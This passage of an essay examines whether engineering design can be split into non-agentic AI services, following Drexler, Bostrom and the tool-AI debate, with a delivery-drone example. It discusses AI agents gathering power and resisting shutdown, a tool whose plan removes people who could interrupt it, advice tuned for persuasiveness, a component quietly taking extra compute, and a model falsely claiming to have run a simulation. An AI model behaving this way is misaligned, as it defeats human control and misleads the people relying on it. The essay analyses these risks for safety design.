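# Decomposing engineering design and planning into non-agentic AI services

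## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Engineering design turns a need into a description of something that will meet it, including drawings, parts lists, software, and some reason to believe the thing will work. AI systems already do pieces of this work, and future ones may do all of it better than any human engineer. The job could go to a single very capable system, or it could be divided among many AI systems with narrow assignments, each of which does its task and stops, while people choose what to build. Eric Drexler argued for dividing the job in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report covers advanced AI in general and uses design engineering as a worked example.

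Drexler says an effective design system should discuss what people want to build, explore candidate designs, assess their expected performance, and explain its proposals. Engineers designing a delivery drone to carry 2 kg, for example, would want to discuss with the system how far the drone must fly, in what weather, and over whose houses. They would also want to look at several layouts, learn each one's likely flight time and cost before anyone orders parts, and hear why one layout is better than another.

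Drexler then concedes that a system that does all this fits the classic template for a dangerous AI. The template owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even machines that only answer questions could do harm by recruiting people as unwitting tools. The hazardous abilities are modelling the outside world, forming plans, and communicating with humans. A drone design system needs all three. It has to predict how rotors behave in gusts, produce a plan for making the drone, and communicate with the people who will spend money based on its output. Drexler expects great demand for systems with all these abilities, so safety has to come from how the work is organised and the purpose of each part, rather than from leaving the abilities out.

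### What counts as an agent

A *service* is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources and time. This wording is close to that of *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on Drexler's idea on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the drone project, one service might take a rotor's shape and speed, compute for up to ten minutes, and return the thrust and power draw. A service that works inside a larger design system is a *component* of that system.

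A system with a narrow task can still use broad knowledge. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gave the example of machine translation. Translating a chemistry book better requires knowledge of chemistry, some history and human motives, and in principle the system's knowledge could cover everything about the world. Drexler still doesn't see such a system as an agent, because it only turns one string of characters into another.

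A *goal-pursuing agent* selects actions over time to bring about states of the world, beyond any single assigned task. Picture a system with the standing aim of making the firm's drones dominate local delivery. It might work out that the next thing it needs is a better battery, or a friendlier regulator, or more computing power, and nothing in its aim would tell it when to stop. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, restate the standard argument for worrying about this. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and so does control over one's surroundings, so a capable agent may come to protect itself and gather power whatever its original goal was. The rotor calculation offers no such reason, because nothing that happens after the ten minutes counts towards the result. (That is a fact about the task. Whether a particular trained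 network has learned only the task is a harder matter.)

A system is *non-agentic* if it lacks the properties of a goal-pursuing agent: aims beyond its task, plans that outlast the task, and a stake in its own continued operation. A program that searches a hundred thousand shapes for the lightest motor arm that will not crack, prints the best one and exits is non-agentic, even though it optimises intensively.

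The boundary is blurry, as Drexler admits. In the talk, he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria, but he also counts it as a service because its goals are bounded. Bengio and colleagues say agency comes in degrees and depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. Anyone who calls a design system non-agentic is therefore making a claim about how far it is from the open-ended case, and ought to say which properties the claim rests on.

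The AI industry, meanwhile, has settled on a different meaning. A *tool-using agent* is a language model that acts in a loop with tools until a task is done. For example, a model might write a drone's flight-control code, run it in a simulator, read the error log, edit the code and repeat until the tests pass. The programmer Simon Willison had long avoided the word "agent" because everyone seemed to mean something different by it, but in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) adopted the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. At an Anthropic workshop that May, Willison had heard agents defined as models using tools in a loop, with no mention of a goal. OpenAI's press material in October, which Willison found confusing, described an agent as a system that can do work independently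 on behalf of the user.

None of these definitions includes aims beyond the task. The model that stops when the flight-control tests pass may be a service, but the same model may not be one if it has a broad brief, a budget and six months to run.

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 use "agent" in the industry sense, which makes them easy to misread. An experiment that compares a "multi-agent system" with a "single agent" is comparing two ways of arranging language models with tools. The *single agent* is one tool-using agent that does the whole job in one continuous context, with its earlier work still available. If it performs better, the result bears on whether dividing the work reduces performance. It does not show that good design requires a goal-pursuing agent, because possibly neither system contained one.

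*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on AI openness and safety, avoids a binary definition of agency and counts tool use and planning as signs of a higher degree of it. By that measure, the rotor service becomes more agentic when it calls a fluid-dynamics solver. That may be a fair description of how the service works, but calling the solver does not change its aims.

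### The argument over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned whether powerful AI has to be an agent before Drexler did. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One part, which a forum post reprints as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, objected that the group assumed any advanced AI would be an agent. Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, but has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

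Karnofsky explained the difference using two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky thought that wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose to have the program summarise instead of act. He also addressed the difficulty that gathering more data is itself a way of acting on the world. His tool would take its data as given and, if more data would help, explain why and suggest how to collect it. For example, a drone design tool would propose a wind-tunnel test and leave the engineers to book it.

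Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), objecting mainly that the plain-English description hides the hard parts. Karnofsky had sketched a program that runs through all possible actions and reports the best. No real planner can do that for hard problems, so it has to search selectively, and what it finds will depend on the quirks of the search as well as on the user's request. The sketch also assumes components that understand what the user wants, predict consequences, and explain the answer. Explaining the answer is itself hard. If the planner outputs a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, no human can confirm by reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted. If plans are also required to be understandable, the search starts to favour outputs for their effect on the reader.

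Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally asks before acting. Human advice usually takes too much effort to get or adds too little, so a car changes its fuel mix without consulting the driver, and a factory robot moves without suggesting motions and waiting for approval.

For engineering, the protein example is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can make the molecule and test it, and engineers routinely accept parts whose behaviour they could not derive from first principles. The point about the time and effort that advice takes has held up much better. A coding model that runs its own tests forty times without asking anyone illustrates the same point as the fuel mix example.

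The vocabulary for this subject comes from Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary, defines three of the terms: an *oracle* only answers questions, a *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next, and a *sovereign* acts on its own in pursuit of possibly long-range objectives. In the companion notes, *Superintelligence 16*, a reader quotes his definition of a *tool* as a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour. Bostrom thought each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ more in how people might control them than in what they can ultimately do. He also suggested that anyone who would have to confine a genie physically might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints, which is close to what an AI design service would provide.

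Bostrom was less comfortable with tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, quotes passages in which he imagines a programmer who writes down a formal criterion of success and leaves the machine to find a solution. A sophisticated search will plan where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone likely to interrupt. Bostrom concluded that the safety of a tool "may be illusory", and that in that case it would be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see which criteria determine its output. He also doubted that special-purpose software could ever cover the range of tasks in a modern economy, because the tasks would change before anyone had finished writing the software.

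Drexler called his answer to the problem of coverage *comprehensive AI services*. The services include developing new services, so the existing stock of AI technology can produce something to handle an unfamiliar task. The generality lies in that whole stock and in the research and development that extends it, with agents as one class of product among others.

Drexler also answers part of the worry about manipulation. Let V(a) be the expected value of the outcome if a client follows advice a, and p(a) the probability that the client follows it. If rejected advice counts as zero, an adviser optimised for results maximises p(a) × V(a), and it can raise its score by making bad advice more persuasive. An adviser optimised for results *given acceptance* maximises V(a) alone, so making advice more persuasive doesn't raise its score. Drexler grants that the options can still be bad if the system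 assesses them badly, and that competition among vendors may still reward appealing advice.

### Three claims

Applied to engineering, Drexler's thesis is really three claims, which can fail separately.

1. *Design work divides into subtasks.* Drexler's own architecture runs from a conversation about the need, through a formal *specification* (the statement of objectives and constraints that a design must meet), to repeated proposing and testing. He observes that human organisations divide design work in the same general way.
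2. *The subtasks need no goal-pursuing agent.* No component in his scheme has the job of optimising its own structure or of optimising a "utility function over states of the world", a score for every way the world might turn out. Off-task activity wastes resources, so he expects development to select against it.
3. *Human oversight adds value and need not slow the work.* Finding out what people want is part of designing, so the time it takes is no more a delay than the time spent on stress analysis.

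Ordinary engineering practice supports the claim that design can be divided into separate tasks, at least for ordinary products. The argument from efficiency is weaker, because it counts against activity that is useless for the task, whereas Bostrom worried about activity that is useful for it. A layout planner that quietly secured extra computing time might return better drone designs and do well under the selection that Drexler relies on.

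His detailed argument about speed is too narrow to support the claim. It covers basic AI research, where people can set objectives and watch for trouble from outside the working loop. He explicitly excludes applications that directly affect the world, and says many of them will need extensive human involvement. A delivery drone is such an application. For decisions of this sort, he makes a separate argument about strategy, that when stakes are high and urgency is low, people have time to choose among excellent options and good reason to keep the choice for themselves. That seems right for the decision about which drone to build, but it is much less clear for the several hundred small decisions that come before it. He also doesn't think oversight is enough, since people can get what they think they want and be worse off.

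### Two objections and four tests

The objection from structure is that the parts of a hard design are so interdependent that something must keep track of the whole design. On this view, whatever does so, whether the strongest component or the coordinator that assigns tasks and combines results, will turn out to be the agent that the division was supposed to avoid. The objection from competition is that people are slower and scarcer than AI systems, so firms that keep people in the work will lose to firms that do not. Gwern adds that agents will also be more intelligent than non-agentic systems.

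Researchers who favor non-agentic AI concede that little needs to be added to a service to make it an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it. They acknowledge that someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continuously feeding it the observations that follow each action. A set of design services run in a loop could be turned into an agent in the same way.

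Someone who has to build or approve such a system can put the dispute into four tests.

1. *Each part can be specified.* Before a component runs, someone can write down what it receives, what it must return and what would count as a wrong answer. This is easy for rotor thrust and hard for "pleasant to have overhead".
2. *No part has aims beyond its task.* The coordinator has to meet this standard along with the rotor service, and the evidence has to come from what a component does and can reach, since its job title proves nothing.
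3. *People can steer at a bearable cost.* The cost includes engineers' hours and days of delay, and steering means that a reviewer who dislikes a proposal can change the outcome.
4. *The whole performs about as well as a single agent.* The comparison is fair only if both get the same request and a similar budget. A divided system that spends twice the money on a worse drone will find few buyers, however safe it is.

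## The steps from a request to a finished design

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a drone that can carry 2 kg of medicine to a customer's garden and fly back. In section 26 of his Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler describes how a request like this could become a finished design. The system's core proposes designs and tests them. Two layers of translation connect the core to the client, and a shared library holds earlier work. Developers have to build the design tools beforehand, and afterwards somebody has to screen the finished design, put it into use and record how it performs.

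### From conversation to specification

The top layer is a conversational interface. It turns the client's words, sketches, gestures and references to earlier designs into an abstract but informal description. The pharmacy might begin by asking for something small and quiet that gets a parcel across town. After a few questions, the interface would have a list: a 2 kg parcel, 25 minutes in the air, ordinary wind, low noise over houses, and nobody on the ground to help with the landing. The interface also explains to the client what a proposed layout would be like to own.

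Clients leave out a lot because it seems obvious. For example, a pharmacy asking for a delivery drone may never mention that it shouldn't lower a parcel onto a child. Drexler would supplement conversations with clients with models that predict what people approve and disapprove of. These would help catch forgotten concerns, include standard features by default and drop options with predictably bad side effects. He grants that such models can miss consequences nobody foresaw.

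*Agent4RE* (2026) describes a version of this step for software projects, in which an inner loop of language-model agents draws out requirements and drafts a specification, and an outer loop repeatedly revises the draft. Human and AI raters scored its two enhanced versions about 0.8 points above two baseline systems on a four-point scale. They rated only the documents, and a client who likes a document may still dislike the product built from it.

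The second layer turns the informal list into a formal specification. "Quiet" becomes a sound level at a stated distance, and "ordinary wind" becomes a wind speed. Engineers can write requirements about the order of events in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Suppose the pharmacy wants the drone to head home when its battery runs low. A careless translation would be "always, if the battery is low, the drone eventually heads home", which a drone would satisfy even if it made two more deliveries before turning round. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), off-the-shelf language models translated 11 of 15 requirements perfectly or almost perfectly. They did well where the text clearly stated a condition, a response and a time span. They had more trouble choosing the basic propositions that make up a formula.

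One request can fit many specifications, so even a perfect translator would have to choose among them. The request for a drone wing in *Engineering.ai* (2025) gives exact dimensions, an aluminium alloy and a range of cruise speeds, but it also asks for a wing that is "lightweight and efficient" with as little noise as possible. An AI agent called the Chief Engineer had to decide which designs to explore. It varied the thickness and curvature of a few standard wing profiles, which was a sensible design decision but not one the client had made.

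Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, show how much can depend on such decisions. In their method, a language model drafts the equations and constraints that define the design problem, and a person revises them before any search begins. Their quadcopter model estimates the power needed to hover as

P = (mg)^(3/2) / (η√(2ρA))

where m is the loaded mass, g is gravitational acceleration, η is an efficiency factor, ρ is the density of air and A is the total area that the propellers sweep. For a 7 kg drone (parcel included) with four 15-inch propellers and their efficiency figure of 0.55, P comes to about 978 watts. The 7 kg is an assumption, since in a real design the mass depends on the battery and the battery on the mass. Their model adds a constant 5 watts and counts only 80% of the battery's listed energy as usable. A 500 watt-hour battery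 then gives 24.4 minutes of hovering, and the drone fails the pharmacy's 25-minute requirement. Count all of the listed energy and the same drone hovers for 30.5 minutes and passes.

Wilhelm and colleagues ran into this same disagreement when they compared two models of a small wheeled robot, one written with an AI's help and one written independently by an expert. Only 7 of the 34 best designs under the AI-assisted model met all the expert's constraints, and only 29 of the expert's 69 best designs clearly met the constraints of the AI-assisted model. Battery endurance was the largest source of disagreement, because only the expert's model was based on the battery's full listed energy. The researchers don't treat either model as the truth. Anyone who approves a specification therefore needs to see each number and the assumptions behind it.

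### Proposing and testing

Once there is a specification, the core of the system repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Drexler includes tacit or very general constraints, such as not endangering bystanders. For the pharmacy, a generator might combine motors, propellers, batteries and frames from a catalogue into 200 layouts, and a tester would predict the weight, flight time, noise and cost of each.

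A language model can also pick the parts directly. Wilhelm and colleagues tested this as a baseline by giving GPT-5.5 the same requirements and catalogues in 30 separate runs across the two robots. They could not verify any of the resulting designs as feasible. Of the 30, 23 broke at least one constraint, and the other seven used parts whose catalogue entries lacked the necessary data. The comparison puts the direct method at a disadvantage, because GPT-5.5 had neither the solver nor the set of constraints that the researchers later used to judge its choices. Still, the missing data matters, because an engineer needs a motor's continuous power rating to know whether it will overheat.

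*Multi-Domain Physics-Based MDO of Multirotor UAVs* (Burela and Sujit, 2026) describes AeroEval, a program that could serve as the tester and contains no language model. A caller has to supply only a payload, a maximum size and a mission duration, and the rest of the 57 inputs have defaults. AeroEval returns a breakdown of the weight, a list of purchasable parts, the energy used in each phase of flight and the reasons for any violation. It stops when two successive estimates of take-off mass differ by less than a gram, and it abandons the calculation if the estimate passes 150 kg. On 19 commercial drones, its predictions of take-off weight were off by 7.2% on average. It was less accurate on the DJI FlyCart 30, a large cargo drone that weighs 40 kg, for which it predicted 35 kg.

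AeroEval doesn't simulate gusts, so another component would have to check the pharmacy's wind requirement. When a drone can't stay up for the requested time, AeroEval shortens the mission to a length the drone can manage, and aborts only if less than 5% of the requested time is left. This may help a hobbyist, but in a larger system the client should decide whether to relax a requirement, so the system ought to treat a shortened mission as a failed test.

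The cycle as a whole also needs a limit. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with software that calculates stresses and deflections in building structures and checks them against building codes. When a beam sags too far, the checker reports to the model how much to change the dimensions and in which direction. After ten unsuccessful rounds, the system issues a warning and leaves the decision to the user. Over 44 cases, compliance rose from 56.8% without this feedback to 98.6% with it.

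### The library, the tools and the drone in use

If the pharmacy project produces a good parcel-release latch, the next project should be able to reuse it with different dimensions. To allow this, Drexler's shared library stores new designs in an abstract, indexed form. He returned to the idea in his 2023 essay *Role Architectures* because a library creates a difficulty for his approach. He wants AI systems to work in episodes, starting each task afresh, but a library lets one task leave information for another. To address this, he proposes storing entries that people can interpret and audit, though he expects that this may reduce capability somewhat.

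*AGENT* (2025) trained a language model on a library of past drone designs, AircraftVerse, both to generate new designs and to predict the results of the dataset's physics simulator. The library is then encoded in model weights, which nobody can read entry by entry. Because the same network proposes and tests designs, a single error may lead it to propose an odd layout that flies badly and also give that layout a good score.

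Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, propose that chemical engineers manage their designs the way programmers manage code. Machine-readable files under version control describe the whole plant. Engineers enter each figure once and link everything that depends on it, so when a flow rate changes, they can see immediately which pipes are affected. A team can try out a new layout on a separate branch without changing the official design. The same arrangement would suit the drone, where a new motor affects the arms, the wiring and the battery. Schweidtmann and Demeyer also warn that an error in one template from a shared library can spread to many designs.

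Developers build and improve the components in a separate process, before work on any particular design begins. Drexler expects this process to combine general progress in AI with experience from the field of application. Burela and Sujit did something like it on a small scale when they fitted three of AeroEval's coefficients to 20 hobbyist and older drones, froze them, and only then tried the program on the commercial ones. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, trained one component, a small language model, to choose a method of calculation. They made up 150 practice problems, ran every available solver on each to find which type of method suited it, and trained the model on the answers. In both cases the learning took place before the job, and the component did not change during it.

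Designs that pass screening and compare well with their rivals go into use. The pharmacy might first fly a prototype over a field with a sandbag on board before flying it near a house. If winter flights then turn out shorter than predicted, the logs should lead to a correction in the battery model and perhaps a request for a bigger battery. Schweidtmann and Demeyer recommend that lessons from operation start a new, traceable change request. They warn against relying too heavily on the comparison with software, because a programmer can withdraw a faulty release within minutes, while a badly specified vessel may already have been built in steel.

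Drexler's diagram names the steps and what passes between them, but it leaves out stopping conditions and limits on access. For the pharmacy's drone, a builder might fill them in like this:

| Component | Input | Output | Stops when | No access to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Client's words and sketches | Informal list of needs | Client confirms the list | Records of which sales pitches worked |
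| Specification | Confirmed list, regulations | Requirements, each with a test or a note that none exists | Every need has a requirement or a question for the client | Ordering and payment systems |
| Generator | Specification, parts catalogue, library entries | Up to 200 layouts | 200 layouts or one hour | The tester's settings |
| Tester | One layout, the specification | Predicted performance, reasons for failure | Calculation settles or reaches its limit | Permission to change the layout or the requirements |
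| Library | A query, or a tested design with its results | Matching entries, or a new entry | It has answered the query or saved the entry | Client identities, permission to overwrite old entries |
| Screening | Best layouts, test reports, rival products | Shortlist with costs and risks | Every layout has a report | The generator's arguments for its own layouts |
| Monitoring in use | Flight logs, predicted performance | Fault reports, change requests | The agreed trial period ends | Permission to alter the design |
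| Tool development | Logged errors, new AI methods | New version of a component, with test results | It passes a fixed set of tests or the budget runs out | Live projects |

Hiding the tester's settings from the generator stops it from tuning its layouts to the tester's weaknesses, but it may then waste an hour on layouts that could never pass. The steps may also need repeating. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) notes that engineers often understand a design problem fully only as the solution emerges. The pharmacy, for example, may learn from the first test results that a quiet drone needs propellers too wide for its vans. Drexler allows for this by having the specification layer support repeated refinement, so test results have to go back to the client as well as guide the next batch of layouts.

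### Open agencies

In 2023, after large language models had arrived, Drexler recast his proposal as an "open agency". He saw them as systems that generate varied plans on request without seeking goals of their own. The new version describes roles instead of the steps in his earlier diagram. Generative models propose plans, and a range of critics help compare them. Someone then chooses a plan, a role that *Role Architectures* assigns to humans. Task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan a little at a time, within schedules and budgets, while independent monitors check the results and prompt revisions.

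For the drone, several models would propose layouts. One critic might look for sources of noise and another for ways the latch could jam. After the pharmacy picked a layout, a purchasing service would order parts for one prototype, and the monitors would compare its flights with the predictions before anyone paid for twenty more.

The critics in the 2023 model fill a gap in the 2019 diagram. Scoring against a specification works well for flight time but cannot catch a flaw that nobody thought to write down. But the 2023 model is less suited to engineering in that it has no formal specification. Goals arrive as prompts, and if the prompt says "quiet", each critic has to decide what quiet means. A builder would probably want to keep the specification from 2019 and add the critics from 2023.

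Drexler recommends this structure for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which call for many skills coordinated over time. He says a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car. Designing the drone resembles the first kind of job, while the software that keeps it level in flight does something closer to driving.

Drexler restated the idea in January 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, calling it "agency architectures". The roles are much the same, but he describes them in terms of human institutions, where planning teams develop alternatives, decision-makers choose, operational units carry out bounded tasks, and monitoring leads to revised plans. He observes that spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything and no unified agent controls the whole. He also makes the stronger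 claim that the pattern works with superintelligent-level ability in every role and produces trustworthy results even if individual components are unreliable.

The Moon example is good evidence that a divided organisation can do very hard engineering. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because no human organisation has had to check the work of planners far more capable than everyone in it. Drexler would have equally capable AI critics check the planners' work. That could work, but it depends on the critics making different mistakes from the planners.

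### One model in every role

In *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler writes that dividing the labour among components does not require making each one less capable or limiting its knowledge to its own part of the job. Large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles, he writes, and he suggests that similar roles may need only different prompts.

Drexler sees little reason to give up the transparency of divided work when one intelligent model can help design the roles and then fill them. He also considers the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, the observation that simple methods have tended to beat elaborate ones. He thinks the lesson applies to how developers build and train models, and that using a universal model doesn't mean using one prompt for every task. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle who should plan the workflow, since a capable model might plan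 its own as it goes along.

Jeon and colleagues' system for estimating the risk of structural failure already works roughly this way. It has six components. One is an ordinary program that runs code, and another is the small model they trained to choose a method. A single open-weight language model fills the other four roles, from reading the engineer's description to explaining the result. The roles differ in their instructions and in their "data contracts", which fix the fields and formats each component must pass on. For example, the component that reads the description has to return every uncertain quantity with its probability distribution. It prompts the user for any missing information instead of guessing.

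When one model fills every role, the components are separated only by what each call receives, which tools it can use, what it must return and whether anything carries over to the next call. Hiding the generator's reasoning from the critic prevents that reasoning from influencing the critic, but the critic can still make the same mistakes because it is the same model. If the model has wrong information about how a certain battery performs in frost, it may choose that battery in one role and approve it in another. Schweidtmann and Demeyer make the same point about chemical plants, arguing that a reviewing agent built on the same model as the designing agent is not truly independent and that its output is only evidence for a human reviewer. A bench test in a freezer would catch the battery mistake whichever model had made it.

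Drexler's 2019 report predicts components more specialised than those in his diagram, because designing integrated circuits calls for different methods from designing aircraft structures. A general model could still handle both if the specialisation lies mostly in the tools. It would call a circuit simulator on one job and a stress calculator on the next.

### Whether a single agent must do the same work

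Drexler argues that these steps would still be necessary even if one very capable agent could take the request and hand back a drone. The agent would still have to understand the client, settle what counts as success, think of candidate designs and predict how they would behave. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," he writes in the 2019 report, and he adds that his system is no more complex than a black-box agent with the same engineering skills.

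He is right about the tasks. Nothing can reliably produce a drone that hovers for 25 minutes without somehow relating the battery's energy to the power the motors draw. A system that does this badly may give a client unverifiable parts lists, as GPT-5.5 did.

It doesn't follow that each task needs its own component. An experienced engineer may sketch an arm, estimate its weight and drop a requirement within a minute, and write down only the sketch. A single agent could work the same way, and might do better because nothing gets lost in a hand-off. With separate components, somebody also has to define message formats, handle failures and decide which component may change what. A single agent can avoid much of this work. So Drexler's claim that the two systems are equally complex needs more support than the fact that they perform the same tasks.

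Drexler calls the degree of integration "a matter of convenience" and mentions two advantages of modularity, that it isolates faults and makes the system's workings easier to see. Those are good reasons for separating the components, but they have to be weighed against the drawbacks. The person who signs off the pharmacy's drone gains a lot from a separate specification, because they can find the assumption about usable battery energy and challenge it. A firm that cares only about average performance would want evidence that the separation produces better drones, or at least that it doesn't make them much worse.

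### Where engineers put the boundary now

Engineers who use language models do split their systems into parts, but the strictest separation is between the language models and ordinary calculation software. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues tested this arrangement at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine components. The task was to prepare new load data for a strength analysis of an engine part. The data had arrived in a different file format, in imperial units and with different names for some of the connection points, and the engine manufacturer had asked for a 4% increase in the forces along one axis. A fixed script would have failed on the file format. The units and the 4% correction were more dangerous, because a script could have produced wrong numbers without an error message.

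Pradas-Gómez and colleagues used a single tool-using agent. It read the company's written procedure, noticed all four changes, wrote a short program to adapt the data and passed the result to the company's load-processing tool. It got the right answer in all ten runs. The test covered only one task, and the researchers had to add to the written procedure some steps that experienced engineers knew but had not written down. But it shows that a firm can have inspectable calculations without a team of AI components.

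Jeon and colleagues also have the language model write code for established solvers instead of estimating failure probabilities itself. On 20 test problems, the median error in the failure probability was 3.8%, compared with 76.6% when the main language model answered the same problems directly, without tools. In one of these direct answers, the model wrote that "running this simulation" had given certain values, although it had no means of running anything. The gap in error is a strong argument for executing code but a much weaker one for having six components, because the researchers did not try a single agent with access to the same solvers.

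The worst result in that study came from a choice the language models made before the calculation. For a bridge girder, the system selected a fast approximate method that did not suit the problem, and it calculated a failure probability of 0.12% when the reference value was 2.3%. The solver's arithmetic was correct, and the data contracts did not catch the error because they can check that a method has been named but not whether it is suitable. The system offers a more refined calculation after a result like this, but the user has to know to accept it.

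Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose the same boundary for chemical plants. Agents would propose changes, deterministic tools would check them, and engineers would review and authorise each one. The tools would confirm, for instance, that a valve in the piping diagram also exists in the 3D model, and that a rerouted pipe still leaves the pump with enough pressure. They expect checking to limit how fast the work goes, since agents can produce designs faster than anyone can verify them. Their worked example, a 20% increase in a plant's capacity, is hypothetical. Demeyer has used similar methods in early industrial pilots and runs a company that develops software for this purpose.

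### An experiment with chips

Chip designers usually describe hardware at a low level, stating what the circuits do on each clock tick. They can also write a program in C++ and let a compiler work out the timing and produce the low-level description. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2026) investigates which approach works better for AI agents. This is directly relevant to Drexler's architecture because the C++ program is a formal layer between the request and the finished design.

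Ding and colleagues tested two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, each set to reason at length, with the same agent software and time limits. For each task, the agent received a specification, a correct but unoptimised C++ program, one test input and a limit on chip resources. It had up to five rounds of at most an hour each. After each round, it learned how fast its design ran and whether the design had passed hidden tests. In one condition the agent wrote the low-level description, and in another it wrote C++ for the compiler. They also tried a combined method, in which the agent wrote C++ and then edited the compiler's low-level output.

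Designs that went through C++ ran 2.31 times as fast as direct low-level designs, and the combined method raised this to 2.62. Both figures are geometric means (the nth root of the product of n speedups), which limit the influence of any one very large speedup. The benchmark has 11 tasks, but the 2.62 comes from 13 pairings of a model with a task, covering eight tasks. Two tasks belonged to a separate comparison, the researchers did not try the combined method on another, and Gemini produced no valid low-level design for three. The combined method also had a second set of rounds to improve its designs, so 2.31 is the fairer figure. Each experiment ran only once, and the researchers say that a simple change to the prompt might help or hurt either approach considerably.

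The speed came from the years of human design knowledge built into the compiler, as one task shows. The chip had to remove duplicate boxes around objects that a robot's camera had detected. In C++, Gemini needed two short instructions to have the compiler build a circuit that processed 256 boxes at once. When Gemini wrote the low-level description directly, its circuit handled 32 boxes at a time in one stage and eight in another, and took nearly 15 times as many clock cycles. The faster circuit was also more than 20 times as large by one measure. The weaker model benefited most from using C++. On six tasks, it achieved 40% of the stronger model's speed in low-level design and 95% when both used C++.

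In the combined method one agent worked at both levels, so the gain came from the formal layer and the compiler, not from dividing the work among agents. The formal layer also limited GPT's control over the chip. On two small tasks, GPT did better with direct low-level design, by factors of 1.78 and 1.85, because it could specify exactly where to place data, while in C++ it could only give hints. Once GPT could edit the compiler's output, it beat its own direct design on one of these tasks and came within about 10% of it on the other. A drone generator might similarly need a way around the limits of its specification, such as a detailed report from the tester on why a layout failed instead of only a pass or fail.

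## Where to divide a design whose parts depend on each other

Drexler's architecture divides the work by activity, with one AI component to write the specification, another to propose layouts and another to test them. If a drone has only a dozen catalogue parts, a single generator can choose them all together. A larger product has too many parts for that, so the builder also has to divide the product itself, perhaps assigning the battery design to one AI component and the frame design to another. But a heavier battery needs a stronger frame, which in turn needs a bigger battery to lift it. This kind of dependence, where changing one part forces a change in another, is called *coupling*. Engineers had methods for handling it decades before AI components were available.

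### Nearly independent parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained why scientists can often study a complicated system piece by piece. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The rooms are well insulated from each other, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles all start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

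Heat flow between the cubicles can be described by a table of numbers r_ij, each giving the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small limit ε. Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each block behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only through aggregates such as a room's average temperature.

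A builder would like the parts of a design to behave like the rooms, so that the component designing the drone's parcel latch could work alone for an hour and give the rest of the system only a few totals, such as the latch's weight and the load on its mountings. Those totals make up the *interface*, the agreed inputs and outputs through which two components exchange work.

Testing parts separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, they can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts. A generator has the same advantage when it can test a latch without choosing a battery, but not when the right battery depends on the frame, because then it can't test batteries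 on their own.

Independence also protects finished work. Simon tells of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. When Tempus stops to answer the phone, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts and joins those into larger groups, so he loses only a few minutes' work. Simon estimates that if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. A change request can undo design work in the same way, but the team loses little if the latch design remains valid when the battery changes.

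Simon warns that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thinks systems in nature often are, because systems with stable parts have had time to evolve. A new product has no such history. He also found an exception in economics, where the flows between industries form fairly neat blocks but consumption has strong links to most of them. An aircraft's mass is similar, because every part adds to it and it affects every part that has to lift or hold the rest.

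### A matrix for the drone

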